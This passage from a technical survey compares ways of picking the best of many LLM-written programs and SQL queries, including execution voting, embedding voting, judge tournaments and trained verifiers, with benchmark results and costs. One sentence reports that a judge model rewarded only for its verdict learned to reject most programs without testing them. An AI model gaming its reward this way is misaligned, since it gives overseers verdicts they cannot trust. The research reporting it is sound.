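Both ExPairT-LLM and S\* assume that judges struggle to compare whole programs. This was fair for the models of 2024, but newer ones do much better. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare programs in pairs without running them. They used 131 LiveCodeBench problems, with four candidate programs for each from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Sonnet picked a correct program for 86.3% of the problems, against 76.0% for a random pick and 87.0% for a perfect selector, so it failed on only one problem that had a correct candidate.

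On such problems, showing outputs to the judge could hardly have raised its score. It may help more when the judge is weak or the programs are too long to follow by reading. Training is another way to improve a weak judge. Qin and colleagues trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters for this kind of comparison, and it reached 84.7%.

### When the judge does not know the answer

Running the programs shows that they differ but not which one is wrong, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict*. For example, two programs for the neighbour-removal problem returned 159 and 167, and neither total looked wrong. A judge could choose between them reliably only by solving the problem for the same seven numbers.

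Outputs are easier to judge when the inputs are small, since a capable model can work through a list of three or four numbers without running code. But the prompt that ExPairT-LLM uses to find differences requires only that the input be valid, and a bug may show only on large inputs. When the judge can't work out the answer, it may prefer whichever output looks more plausible.

Invalid inputs can also mislead the judge. ExPairT-LLM runs the programs to confirm that a proposed input separates them, but it doesn't check that the task allows the input. For `divisors` and the input −4, a judge would probably prefer an empty list to an error. If all the correct programs in the cluster raise the error and a wrong one returns the empty list, that preference eliminates the correct programs.

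### When no separating input turns up

The judge's search for separating inputs can also fail. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, collected 324 subtly wrong contest programs that human experts had broken. They removed cases that random inputs could expose. The best models of the time found a failing input for fewer than 9% of the programs.

The models did little better when they also had a correct program to compare with the wrong one, which is the same problem that ExPairT-LLM poses within a cluster. With both programs, the best model, o3-mini, succeeded on 9.3%. The much higher rates on HumanEval, 61% and 72%, suggest that the search works on short functions but can fail on contest code.

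Models have improved since then. Deng and colleagues tested newer ones on 1,046 wrong programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Claude Opus 4.8 found a failing input for 67.1% of them, and the best model for 77.0%. Sinha and colleagues used different programs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Training helps here too, as it did for the Agentic Verifier: it raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate across this set and three others from 40.6% to 62.7% in Deng and colleagues' tests.

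### Programs the method leaves out

ExPairT-LLM needs programs that take an input and return an output that depends only on that input. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen therefore exclude programs with no input, such as one that retrieves fixed settings, programs that return nothing, such as one that updates stored data, and programs that behave randomly or may never finish. They suggest filtering out the random and non-terminating programs beforehand by running each program several times with a time limit. Execution voting has much the same limits, but a judge that reads code can still compare such programs.

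## Accuracy in direct comparisons

Most experiments so far compare a selector with a random pick or with variants of itself. A few test selectors from different families on the same candidates, and the best selector differs among these experiments. Execution voting did as well as or better than a judge tournament on LiveCodeBench, but the tournament beat every kind of vote at the IOI.

### A small model on LiveCodeBench

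Launer and colleagues sampled 64 programs for each problem in version 6 of LiveCodeBench from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. Picking a program at random solved 37.7% of the problems, embedding voting solved 48.1%, and GenCluster's judge tournament solved 52.7%. Functional majority voting beat embedding voting and did at least as well as GenCluster.

Yoshiyama and colleagues count only 131 problems in the benchmark, so embedding voting solved 63 and GenCluster 69. The margin of error on each score is about four percentage points, or five to six problems, which is too large to tell whether the tournament or functional majority voting is better. The gains over a random pick, about 14 problems for embedding voting and 20 for GenCluster, are more likely to be real.

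The benchmark also supplied the test inputs, which helps functional majority voting and GenCluster but not embedding voting.

Embedding voting gained ten points here, but it barely beat a random pick when the candidates came from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One possible reason is that a reasoning model sometimes reaches its token limit before it finishes a program, and embeddings easily separate unfinished answers from complete ones. Launer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

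### The 2025 IOI

Samadi and colleagues also ranked GenCluster's clusters by two kinds of vote, using the same programs and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem.

| How the system chose its submissions | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Clusters ranked by size | 299.87 |
| Clusters ranked by majority vote over outputs | 314.22 |
| Clusters ranked by judge tournament | 446.75 |
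| Gold-medal threshold | 438.30 |

The majority vote over outputs counts how many programs gave each output on each test input, then scores each cluster by adding up the counts for its outputs. Like functional majority voting, it gives credit for partial agreement. It gained 14 points over random submissions, and the tournament gained 147.

Each score comes from a single run, but the tournament's lead of more than 130 points over the votes is too large to be mostly luck. Its narrow margin over the gold threshold could much more easily be luck. The total also combines very different scores on individual problems, from full marks on one to 22.09 out of 100 on another.

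Samadi and colleagues attribute the failure of voting to the difficulty of the problems, for which the model rarely writes a correct program. Some arithmetic supports this. Each subtask's share of the submissions is about eight. If these are picked at random, the chance that at least one is correct is 57% when 10% of the programs for the subtask are correct, but 8% when only 1% are.

Ranking by size always reaches a cluster that holds more than an eighth of the programs, because at most seven others can be larger. It should therefore have beaten random submissions if correct clusters often held between an eighth and a third of the pool. It did no better, so the correct clusters were probably either large enough for both methods to find or too small for either.

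### Five contest benchmarks

Ma and colleagues (2026) tested their Agentic Verifier against six other selectors on five sets of contest problems: 307 from USACO, 175 from LiveCodeBench, 232 from OJBench, 118 from ICPC-Eval (university team contests) and 64 recent ones from CodeForces. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B wrote the candidate solutions.

Each method that runs programs had up to 512 inputs or tests per problem. Qwen3-30B wrote them for every method except the Agentic Verifier, which produced its own. The 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored each program without running it. The table shows pass@1 in per cent with 64 candidates from Qwen3-30B.

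| Selector | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 62.8 | 66.2 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| Reward model | 61.9 | 68.0 | 29.3 | 13.6 | 32.8 |
| MBR-Exec, exact | 68.5 | 69.2 | 32.4 | 19.8 | 33.7 |
| MBR-Exec, soft | 69.6 | 70.0 | 31.8 | 20.5 | 41.8 |
| CodeT | 69.8 | 70.5 | 32.1 | 21.3 | 40.1 |
| CodeRM | 68.4 | 71.4 | 31.3 | 18.5 | 42.3 |
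| Vote on random inputs | 70.2 | 70.4 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 40.1 |
| Vote on Agentic Verifier's inputs | 74.5 | 73.7 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 46.4 |

The Agentic Verifier's inputs gave the best result in all 20 combinations of benchmark, candidate model and pool size (8 or 64), beating the next best selector by 0.1 to 4.4 points. The verifier had trained on pairs of programs written by Qwen3-30B, so it may have learned that model's typical mistakes, but it also led on candidates from Qwen3-235B.

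The reward model was the only judge in this experiment. With 64 candidates, it did worse than a random pick in seven of the ten combinations of benchmark and model. On CodeForces with Qwen3-235B, it matched a random pick at 39.7% with eight candidates and fell to 34.4% with 64. A larger pool gives a weak judge more chances to overrate a wrong program. These results are little evidence about stronger judges that reason before they answer, because Ma and colleagues did not include one.

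The table also gives better evidence on partial credit than the tests on short functions. With eight candidates, the soft form of MBR-Exec beat the exact form in all ten combinations, by 0.6 to 4.9 points. On hard problems, two programs in a pool of eight probably seldom agree on every input, so exact matching finds few matches to count. With 64 candidates, the soft form still did better in eight of the ten combinations.

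Expected outputs helped less on LiveCodeBench and OJBench than on HumanEval, where they raised CodeT's score by more than ten points. Voting on random inputs alone nearly matched CodeT on LiveCodeBench and beat it on the harder OJBench, by 2.0 points with Qwen3-30B and 3.6 with Qwen3-235B. This is consistent with models having trouble working out the right outputs for hard problems, though the two methods also used different inputs.

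Ma and colleagues report that the Agentic Verifier's lead grows with difficulty on OJBench, but their scores by difficulty are inconsistent with their overall scores. With Qwen3-235B, the Agentic Verifier scored 99.9% on easy problems, 80.3% on medium ones and 44.0% on hard ones. These scores can average to the reported 48.6% overall only if about nine in ten problems were hard. With that mix, a random pick would have scored at most 17% overall, but the reported figure is 37.1%.

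### A judge that tests the programs

Deng and colleagues later repeated part of this experiment with a stronger judge. Arbiter, the 35-billion-parameter model they trained, examines one program at a time and can write and run its own tests before accepting or rejecting it. The selector calls Arbiter once or eight times per program and picks at random among the programs with the most acceptances.

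Training rewarded Arbiter mainly for finding an input that breaks a faulty program. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the model learned to reject most programs without testing them, and its verdicts were right 56% to 58% of the time on validation problems.

The next table gives pass@1, in per cent, with 64 candidates. Deng and colleagues generated new candidates from the same two Qwen models, so the scores for Arbiter and the perfect selector come from different candidate pools than the other scores.

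| Selector | Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-30B, OJBench | Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-235B, OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 66.2 | 28.9 | 74.7 | 37.1 |
| Vote on Agentic Verifier's inputs | 73.7 | 34.9 | 82.9 | 48.6 |
| Arbiter, one call per program | 82.6 | 43.6 | 87.7 | 53.3 |
| Arbiter, eight calls per program | 84.6 | 46.3 | 89.3 | 56.1 |
| Perfect selector | 86.3 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 62.1 |

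With eight calls per program, Arbiter achieved 76% to 92% of the possible gain over a random pick, while the vote on the Agentic Verifier's inputs achieved 28% to 46% of the same possible gain. The difference in pools is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since a random pick scored almost the same from the new pools as from the old ones. The methods also used different amounts of computation, which Deng and colleagues did not try to match.

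Arbiter doesn't need the candidates to agree, but it needs extensive training on graded contest programs, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of code.

### Differences between the experiments

The three main comparisons differ in several ways at once.

| | LiveCodeBench test by Launer and colleagues | IOI 2025 | Five contest benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 64 per problem | 5,000 per subtask | 8 or 64 per problem |
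| Answers allowed | 1 | 50 per problem | 1 |
| Inputs | The benchmark's own | 100, generated and checked | Up to 512, generated |
| Judge | Tournament | Tournament | Small reward model |
| Best selector | Functional majority voting, about level with the tournament | Tournament | Vote on the Agentic Verifier's inputs |

None of them changes one of these conditions while keeping the others fixed, so they cannot show which condition decides the winner. The number of answers allowed is probably one factor. On LiveCodeBench, a selector's single choice has to be correct. At the IOI, the tournament only had to rank the right cluster high enough to be submitted, and the system used the contest's scores to decide when to stop working on a subtask. The tournament's IOI score is therefore weak evidence that its top-ranked program would beat the one chosen by a vote.

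Other experiments vary the remaining conditions more cleanly, though most of them use different tasks.

### How common the correct answer is

A judge model can pick the correct answer even when a wrong answer is more common, but a majority vote can't. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, compared the two methods on reasoning questions, mostly multiple-choice. They built 81,390 pools of eight answers and had a judge model rank the answers in each pool. A random pick was right 42.5% of the time, a majority vote 63.8% and the judge's top choice 69.0%.

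The judge's advantage over the vote depended on how often the generating model answered a question correctly. The judge won by 6.0 points on questions where under 12.5% of the answers were correct, and by 7.9 points where 12.5% to 62.5% were. Where more than 62.5% were correct, the vote won by 3.2 points. The judge's lead also varied with the number of answers in the pool. It led by 13.5 points with two answers but had no measurable lead with 14 or 16.

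The judge was also least reliable where the vote was weakest. On the questions with the fewest correct answers, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one less than half the time. Even when Ji and colleagues always showed it exactly two correct and six wrong answers, the judge did worse on questions that the generating model rarely answered correctly, so the shortage of correct answers was not the only cause. The judge still beat the vote on these questions because the vote almost always failed.

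The judge's lead may be so large partly because of how Ji and colleagues generated the answers. Each prompt asked the model to consider an option that varied from sample to sample, though the model could reject it. This may have spread out the answers and weakened the vote. When Mimo v2.5 answered without extended reasoning, the vote was right only 20.3% of the time, while the judge was right 57.7% of the time on the same pools of 16 answers.

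The percentages at which the vote overtakes the judge probably don't apply to programs, which can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer. But the direction of the effect matches the coding results, where the tournament had its largest lead when correct programs were rare.

### How good the judge is

A judge can also do worse than a vote. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a model that judged its own answers scored below self-consistency on five of seven reasoning benchmarks, tied on one, and was 0.1 points ahead on the other.

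A judge model can lose accuracy by failing to return a usable choice, as well as by choosing badly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had each of five low-cost models write three programs for each of 100 LiveCodeBench problems, then read them and name the best. At least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 sets of three, but the judges chose a correct program in only 376. In many sets the judge returned no usable choice, and keeping the first non-empty program in those cases raised the number of correct answers to 437.

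A much simpler rule did better on the same pools. It picked the program that passed the most examples in the problem statement, chose the earliest program in a tie, and got 453 right. In the 98 pools that held both correct and incorrect programs, this rule was right 94 times, while the judge with the fallback was right 78 times.

These problems were fairly easy for the models, so a judge could add little. On 292 pools of three answers to harder mathematics problems, the judge with the same fallback got 186 right and a majority vote got 182, a difference that could be due to chance.

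*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) reports a similar result with eight candidates for each of 150 LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing the program that passed the most tests beat choosing by a score that combined test results, measures of code structure and a judge's rating of code quality. This held at every difficulty level and for both models that wrote candidates.

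Training can make even a very small judge useful. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, learned by reinforcement learning to pick the best of up to 16 solutions. It then beat majority voting on mathematics and coding benchmarks when choosing among solutions that Qwen3-1.7B had also written. At most half the solutions in each training example were correct, so the judge could not succeed just by following the majority.

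### How good the tests are

The clearest evidence on tests comes from circuit designs in Verilog. In *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew ten candidates from each of nine models for every task in two benchmarks, VerilogEval-v2 (156 tasks) and ResBench (56 tasks). They gave every selector the same pools. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, averaged over the nine models.

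| Selector | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 0 | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| Embedding similarity to the request | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| CodeT, tests by the candidates' own model | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| CodeT, tests by GPT-5 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
| Trained judge, 7 billion parameters | 58.5 | 59.5 |
| Perfect selector | 71.3 | 77.8 |

CodeT scored below the judge on both benchmarks when the model that wrote the candidates also wrote the tests, but above the judge on both when GPT-5 wrote them. Nothing else changed, so the quality of the tests alone determined which method scored higher. In the experiment on five contest benchmarks, better inputs also raised the score when the voting rule and candidates stayed the same.

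Selection could also reduce accuracy when a strong model wrote the candidates. On VerilogEval-v2, GPT-5's single answer at temperature 0 was correct on 85.9% of tasks, and every selector in the table did worse. CodeT scored 78.2%, solving 12 fewer tasks, even though GPT-5 wrote its tests.

The embedding method compares each program with the request instead of with the other programs, so its small gains don't show how well embedding voting works. Launer and colleagues' experiment is the only one here that compares embedding voting with both other families on the same candidates.

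### Combining a vote with a judge

A vote and a judge tend to fail on different tasks, so a rule that uses both may be more accurate than either alone. Ji and colleagues gave each answer's vote more weight the higher the judge ranked it. On their pools of eight, accuracy was 70.8% to 71.0% with this rule, compared with 69.0% for the judge's top choice and 63.8% for the plain vote.

For Verilog, Yang, Hu and colleagues grouped the programs by their test results, gave every program in a group the same judge score, and ranked the groups by a mixture of that score and the share of tests passed. This method scored 65.1% on VerilogEval-v2 and 68.3% on ResBench, about five to six points above the best selector in the table. Part of the gain probably came from the judge and the test writer, which they had trained for Verilog.

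When Yang, Hu and colleagues showed the judge model the test results before it gave its verdict, the judge tended to follow the tests and accuracy fell.

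## Cost in tokens, judge calls and running time

Generating the candidates takes the same tokens and time whichever method then chooses among them. To choose, execution voting mostly uses processor time, embedding voting makes short calls to a small model, and judge ranking makes long calls to a large one.

### One task with 64 candidates

Take a task with 64 candidates, 50 test inputs and 20 behavioural clusters.

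| Method | Model calls after sampling | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding voting | 64, to a small embedding model | 2,016 cosine similarities |
| Execution voting | One or two, to write inputs | 3,200 program runs |
| Tournament with ten matches per cluster | 100 to 200, plus the inputs | 3,200 program runs |
| Every pair of clusters compared once | 190, plus the inputs | 3,200 program runs |

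Comparing every pair of 64 candidates takes $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ similarity calculations. With embeddings of 3,072 numbers, these take about six million multiplications, which a processor finishes in well under a second. Jiang and colleagues count $N^2$ runs for a model that reads $N$ candidates in pairs, which would be 4,096 runs here.

The number of judge calls in the tournament depends on whether a match counts for both clusters or only for the one that drew the opponent. With 20 clusters and ten matches each, the first method takes 100 calls and the second takes 200, which is more than the 190 needed to compare every pair once. Limiting the matches saves far more calls when there are many clusters. With 1,000 clusters, the tournament needs 5,000 to 10,000 calls, while a full comparison needs 499,500.

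The number of judge calls rises with the number of clusters, not the number of candidates. In Jiang, Yi and Zhu's test with 50 inputs per task, the candidates formed 1.43 clusters on average, so at least 57% of the tasks had a single cluster and would have needed no judge. Hard problems and extra inputs both produce more clusters and therefore more judge calls.

### Measured costs

Samadi and colleagues used about 7.3 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per program, to generate 5,000 programs for each of the 39 IOI subtasks. The tournament used about 7.3 billion more. If every program had formed its own cluster, the judge would have used at least 3,700 tokens per match. The true figure must be higher, because grouping programs into clusters leaves fewer matches. The 200 generators and validators per subtask added only 4% to the number of programs the model wrote, but running 5,000 candidates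 on 100 inputs takes up to 500,000 runs per subtask.

Execution voting on short Python functions takes far less compute. Jiang, Yi and Zhu report about 10,000 prompt tokens and 10,000 output tokens for 50 candidates, plus about 500 of each for the test inputs. That is 200 output tokens per program, which probably excludes the model's thinking. The 2,500 program runs took 10 to 30 seconds and the model took 90 to 700 seconds, so running the code added 1% to 33% to the wait.

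Launer and colleagues note that functional majority voting runs entirely on CPUs, but their comparison with GenCluster leaves out the work of writing the test inputs, because the benchmark supplied them.

ExPairT-LLM asks a judge model to compare outputs and to search for inputs that separate candidates. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen prove that it needs at most $n(n-1)/2$ questions of each type for $n$ candidates, or 300 of each for 25 candidates. On HumanEval, it averaged 16.1 comparisons and 9.6 searches, about one judge call per candidate in total.

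The number of output comparisons and searches depended on which model wrote the programs. DeepSeek-Coder's programs needed 5.2 comparisons and 14.9 searches, while those from the weaker CodeGen needed 25.4 and 7.6. A better generator produces fewer clusters to compare, but its winning cluster is larger, so the judge has more programs to check within it.

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, embedding voting took 0.1% to 5% as long as self-judging and entropy minimisation. They timed the construction of training pairs, but picking one answer uses the same embeddings, clusters and scores. Embedding voting didn't take longer when a larger model wrote the answers, whereas self-evaluation has to run that model again.

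### Accuracy and programs per second

In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured how fast different methods check programs. They drew 128 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and compared running all the benchmark's tests, running only the first few, and scoring the programs with small reward models without running them. The processors and the graphics card used rent for roughly the same price, so speed is a fair guide to cost.

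The table gives the percentage of problems solved when choosing among 64 candidates, and the number of programs checked per second. CodeContests is a set of contest problems, and the reward model has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | CodeContests, solved | CodeContests, programs per second | HumanEval, solved | HumanEval, programs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 20.7 | 3 | 96.0 | 22 |
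| First ten tests | 17.1 | 121 | 92.5 | 651 |
| First ten tests, then reward model | 18.1 | 66 | 90.1 | 73 |
| Reward model alone | 6.3 | 23 | 81.4 | 64 |
| Most common program text | 2.6 | 64,778 | 84.2 | 48,078 |

Orlanski and colleagues recommend filtering candidate programs with a few tests, then using a reward model to rank those that remain. Across their benchmarks, this was 11.64 times faster than running all the tests and, in relative terms, 8.26% less accurate. The filter helps because reward models overrate programs with small errors, such as `/` in place of `//`, which a single test often exposes.

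However, running only the first ten tests did nearly as well and used less compute. Adding the reward model gained one point on CodeContests but cut the speed by about half. On HumanEval, adding it lost 2.4 points and was nine times slower. Orlanski and colleagues say that reward models are most useful when starting a test has high overhead or when many candidates survive the filter.

At January 2026 prices, checking 100,000 CodeContests programs cost $28 with all the tests, $1.30 to $2.40 with a filter and a reward model, and $0.63 to $0.69 with one or ten tests. Even with all the tests, checking 64 candidates costs less than two cents.

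Voting with the same number of inputs would take more computation than these figures suggest. The tests came with correct outputs, so on CodeContests the checker could stop at a program's first mistake, and the first ten tests eliminated at least 90% of the programs. A vote has no correct outputs to check against, so it has to run the wrong programs on every input too.

### Costs outside the token count

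A single bad candidate can take longer to run than all the others. With 50 inputs and a limit of five seconds per input, a program that times out on every input takes 250 seconds. If one failure disqualifies a program, testing can stop at the first timeout, but giving partial credit requires running the remaining inputs.

Contest programs are also slower than short functions. Orlanski and colleagues found that contest code from two small models took 0.62 to 0.71 seconds per program to run ten tests. At that rate, the 3,200 runs in the worked example would take about three and a half minutes on one processor core. If larger inputs made each run take a second, the total would be 53 minutes on one core, or 50 seconds if the runs were spread evenly over 64 cores.

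Running many programs at once can overload the machine. When Orlanski and colleagues tried to time programs from two larger models, their machine with 64 cores and 256 GB of memory repeatedly hung. Overloading can also change the vote, because a correct program that normally finishes just inside the time limit may time out and land in a different cluster.

Sandboxes also take time to start. Using a fresh one for every run would mean 3,200 starts, or 53 minutes of processor time at one second each. Reusing one sandbox per candidate cuts this to 64 starts, but files left by one run may then affect the next. Orlanski and colleagues did not measure container start-up or dependency installation, and they expect both to matter much more for whole repositories.

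Judge calls also add waiting time, which depends on whether they can run at the same time. The matches in GenCluster's tournament are independent. If each took 20 seconds, 200 matches would take over an hour one after another, or 20 seconds if the provider accepted them all at once. ExPairT-LLM can't run all its judge calls at once, because each round of questions depends on the answers from the previous round.

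### Small models trained as judges

A judge can be a small model that gives short answers. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, trained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters to read a Java task and a program and answer with a single token, 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The training set held 19,484 programs labelled by running tests.

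Cohen's kappa measures how well a judge's verdicts agree with the tests, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training raised Qwen2.5 Coder 3B's kappa from 0.35 to 0.57, which is still only moderate agreement but slightly above the 0.54 that the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini reached without this training. In a sample of wrong programs that the trained judge accepted, 60% contained algorithmic errors it had missed.

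Crupi and colleagues had a small model write ten candidate programs and returned the one that the judge was most confident was correct. They compared this with one answer from the largest model they used from the same family, on 145 tasks repeated ten times. The table gives pass@1 in per cent and the average time per task. The small model and the judge ran on a graphics card costing about $1,000, and the large models on cards costing $1,000 to $17,500.

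| Family (small and large model) | One small answer | Ten small answers and judge | One large answer | Time, small pair | Time, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder (1.3B, 33B) | 32.6 | 44.7 | 42.9 | 10.4 s | 7.9 s |
| OpenCoder (1.5B, 8B) | 36.2 | 47.3 | 42.4 | 12.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (3B, 32B) | 36.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 19.7 s | 6.7 s |
| Phi-4 (mini, 15B) | 20.0 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 24.7 s | 5.3 s |
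| Gemma-3 (4B, 27B) | 41.9 | 47.2 | 54.3 | 25.7 s | 8.5 s |

The small pair was more accurate than the large model in four of the five families, though the difference for DeepSeek Coder could be due to chance. It was slower in all five. Using five candidates instead of ten halved the running times, and Qwen's small pair still scored slightly higher than the large model, at 49.5%. Second and third judges improved the score very little at best and often lowered it.

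Speed determines how many developers a company can serve with one card. Crupi and colleagues estimate that a developer triggers 1.2 suggestions per minute while writing code. At that rate, one $17,500 card running the large Qwen model serves about seven developers, at about $2,300 each. The $1,000 card running the small pair serves two or three, at about $400 each. These figures exclude electricity, the cost of training the judge and the delays when several requests arrive together.

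Crupi and colleagues did not test execution voting, which needs no training. They trained and tested the judge on different tasks from the same three benchmarks, so a company with unusual code would probably have to collect its own graded programs to train a judge.

### More samples or more judging

If a judge call used as many tokens as a candidate, the 100 to 200 calls in the worked example would use enough tokens to generate 100 to 200 more candidates. On mathematics problems with small models, sampling more candidates is usually the better use of those tokens.

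*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared repeated sampling plus a majority vote with methods that have a model criticise, rewrite or choose among its own answers. In each comparison, both approaches generated the same number of tokens. The other methods did not reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten they did reliably worse.

One of these methods drew eight answers and asked the model to pick the best. Choosing the most common of the same eight answers scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on two benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. A strong judge may well reverse the result, but Mirzaei did not test one.

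Even a trained judge can need much more computation than a vote. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had a trained verifier check each answer from Llama-3.1-8B 32 times on MATH problems. The verifier did better than a vote on the same number of answers, but with the tokens spent on checking included, it needed eight times as much computation to match the vote. It eventually beat the vote's best score by 3.8%, at 128 times the computation.

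Using a verifier to decide when to stop sampling can save tokens. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on a trained verifier, the model writes two answers and the verifier scores them. The model writes more only if the verifier rejects both. This method reached accuracy similar to or better than a majority vote's with as little as a third of the tokens. On a set of 2025 competition problems, Qwen3-32B with the verifier reached 77% accuracy using 75% of the vote's tokens.

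Drawing more samples adds little for the extra tokens when a vote's accuracy has levelled off or the correct answer is rare. At the IOI, choosing submissions by cluster size did no better than choosing them at random, and random choice does not improve with a larger pool. Without the judge, nearly all of the 7.3 billion tokens used to generate candidates would therefore have been wasted.

A compromise that uses fewer judge calls is to vote first and call the judge only when the largest cluster is small. In the worked example, comparing only the five largest clusters would take ten calls instead of 190. But this would miss a correct cluster ranked sixth or lower by size, which is when a judge can improve most on a vote.

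## Database queries and repository patches

Execution voting works best on functions that take an input and return a value. A selector can also run database queries and repository patches, but it is harder to tell when two of them agree. A query normally runs on only one database, where two different queries may return the same table by chance. A patch is a set of edits to existing files, so it has no return value to compare.

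### Voting on result tables

The model reads a question and a description of the database's tables, then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Queries that return the same table form a group, and voting means picking one from the largest group. The database is the only test input, so nobody has to generate others.

Running queries can reveal differences that are not obvious from their text. Kikot, Shulgin and Xu (2026), in *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances*, describe two queries that count bank accounts in a Czech region, one searching for "East Bohemia" and the other for "east Bohemia". The database spells the name with a lower-case "e", so the first query returns zero.

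But a single database can also make different queries look alike. Suppose a question asks which customers ordered something in 2025, and one query leaves out the year. If the database contains only orders from 2025, that query still returns the right list. To guard against this, *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) graded each query by running it on ten databases with different contents and requiring the right result on all ten.

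Empty tables are even weaker evidence of agreement. A query that misspells a name and one that joins the wrong tables may both return nothing, and a vote would count them as agreeing. In *R³-SQL*, Han, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that every candidate returned an empty table on 22 of 1,534 questions. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) treats empty results, errors and timeouts differently, because each suggests something different about how close the query is to being correct.

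Equivalent queries can also return tables that differ in row order, rounding or repeated rows. Ullah and Serwadda put rows and columns in a fixed order and round numbers to a fixed precision. Kikot and colleagues also drop duplicate rows and ignore the order of values within a row, because questions rarely specify either. But ignoring the order of values can make a wrong query look correct, such as one that swaps home goals and away goals. Even after these steps, an extra column, such as a customer's name next to the requested ID, splits the vote.

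### Voting and judge models on BIRD

BIRD, one of the benchmarks used to test Universal Self-Consistency, has more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases. The results below come from its development set of 1,534 questions, so each question accounts for about 0.07 percentage points. A query counts as correct if its result matches that of a reference query on the benchmark's database, so an incorrect query can pass if it happens to return the same result.

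Pourreza, Li and colleagues (*CHASE-SQL*, 2025) trained a judge on pairs of queries, one right and one wrong, for questions with known answers. Their selector compares every pair of candidates in both orders, calling the judge only when the two queries return different results, and picks the query with the most wins. With candidates from Gemini 1.5 Pro, it scored 73.0%, against 68.8% for voting and 82.8% for a perfect selector.

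Training was important for choosing between a correct and a wrong query. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct one 60% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 64%, while a trained Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 71%. Asking a model to rank all the candidates in one prompt scored 65.5%, worse than voting.

Later experiments also compared voting with pairwise judges on the same candidates. *JudgeSQL* (Bai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter judge before and after training. Han and colleagues trained their own judge, and *Replacing Training with Memory* (Jeong, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used an untrained one. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

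| Experiment | Model that wrote the queries | Candidates | Voting | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pourreza and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 68.84 | – | 73.01 |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64 | 63.89 | 67.01 | 68.71 |
| Bai and colleagues | XiYanSQL-32B | 64 | 68.51 | 70.08 | 71.90 |
| Han and colleagues | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-32B | 32 | 71.58 | – | 73.34 |
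| Jeong and colleagues | Agentar-Scale-SQL-32B | 32 | 70.93 | 71.06 | – |
| Jeong and colleagues | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B | 32 | 69.95 | 68.12 | – |

Trained judges beat voting by 1.8 to 4.8 points. Untrained judges scored between 1.8 points below voting and 3.1 points above it, and those in the last two rows needed 130 to 185 calls per question.

Bai and colleagues' untrained judge probably did better partly because their method also counts votes. They group the queries by result, have the judge compare one query from each group with one from every other group in both orders, and multiply each group's wins by its size. With eight candidates per question, the untrained judge scored 0.7 to 2.6 points above voting on the four sets of candidates they tested, but 1.6 to 3.6 points below voting when wins weren't multiplied by group size. The trained judge beat voting with or without the multiplication.

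With two groups, size affects the result only when the judge picks different winners in the two orders. If it picks the same winner both times, the loser has no wins to multiply by its size. This may be why weighting helped the untrained judge more. Grouping also reduces judge calls. With 64 candidates from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weighted tournament made 49 calls per question, compared with 876 for a tournament among individual queries.

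Han and colleagues combined a pairwise judge, a second model that scores queries one at a time, and group size to reach 74.25%, 2.7 points more than voting. Their full system reached 75.03%, but the extra 0.8 points came from better candidates rather than better selection. The full system also replaces the candidates when a model decides that none looks right, which happened on 37% of the questions.

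### What the judges learn

Many wrong majorities arise because most of the queries misread the question in the same way. In an example from Han and colleagues, a BIRD question asks how many non-carcinogenic molecules contain chlorine. Two queries count chlorine atoms and return 201, while one counts distinct molecules and returns 71, the correct answer. The results already differ, so running the queries on more databases would not change the vote.

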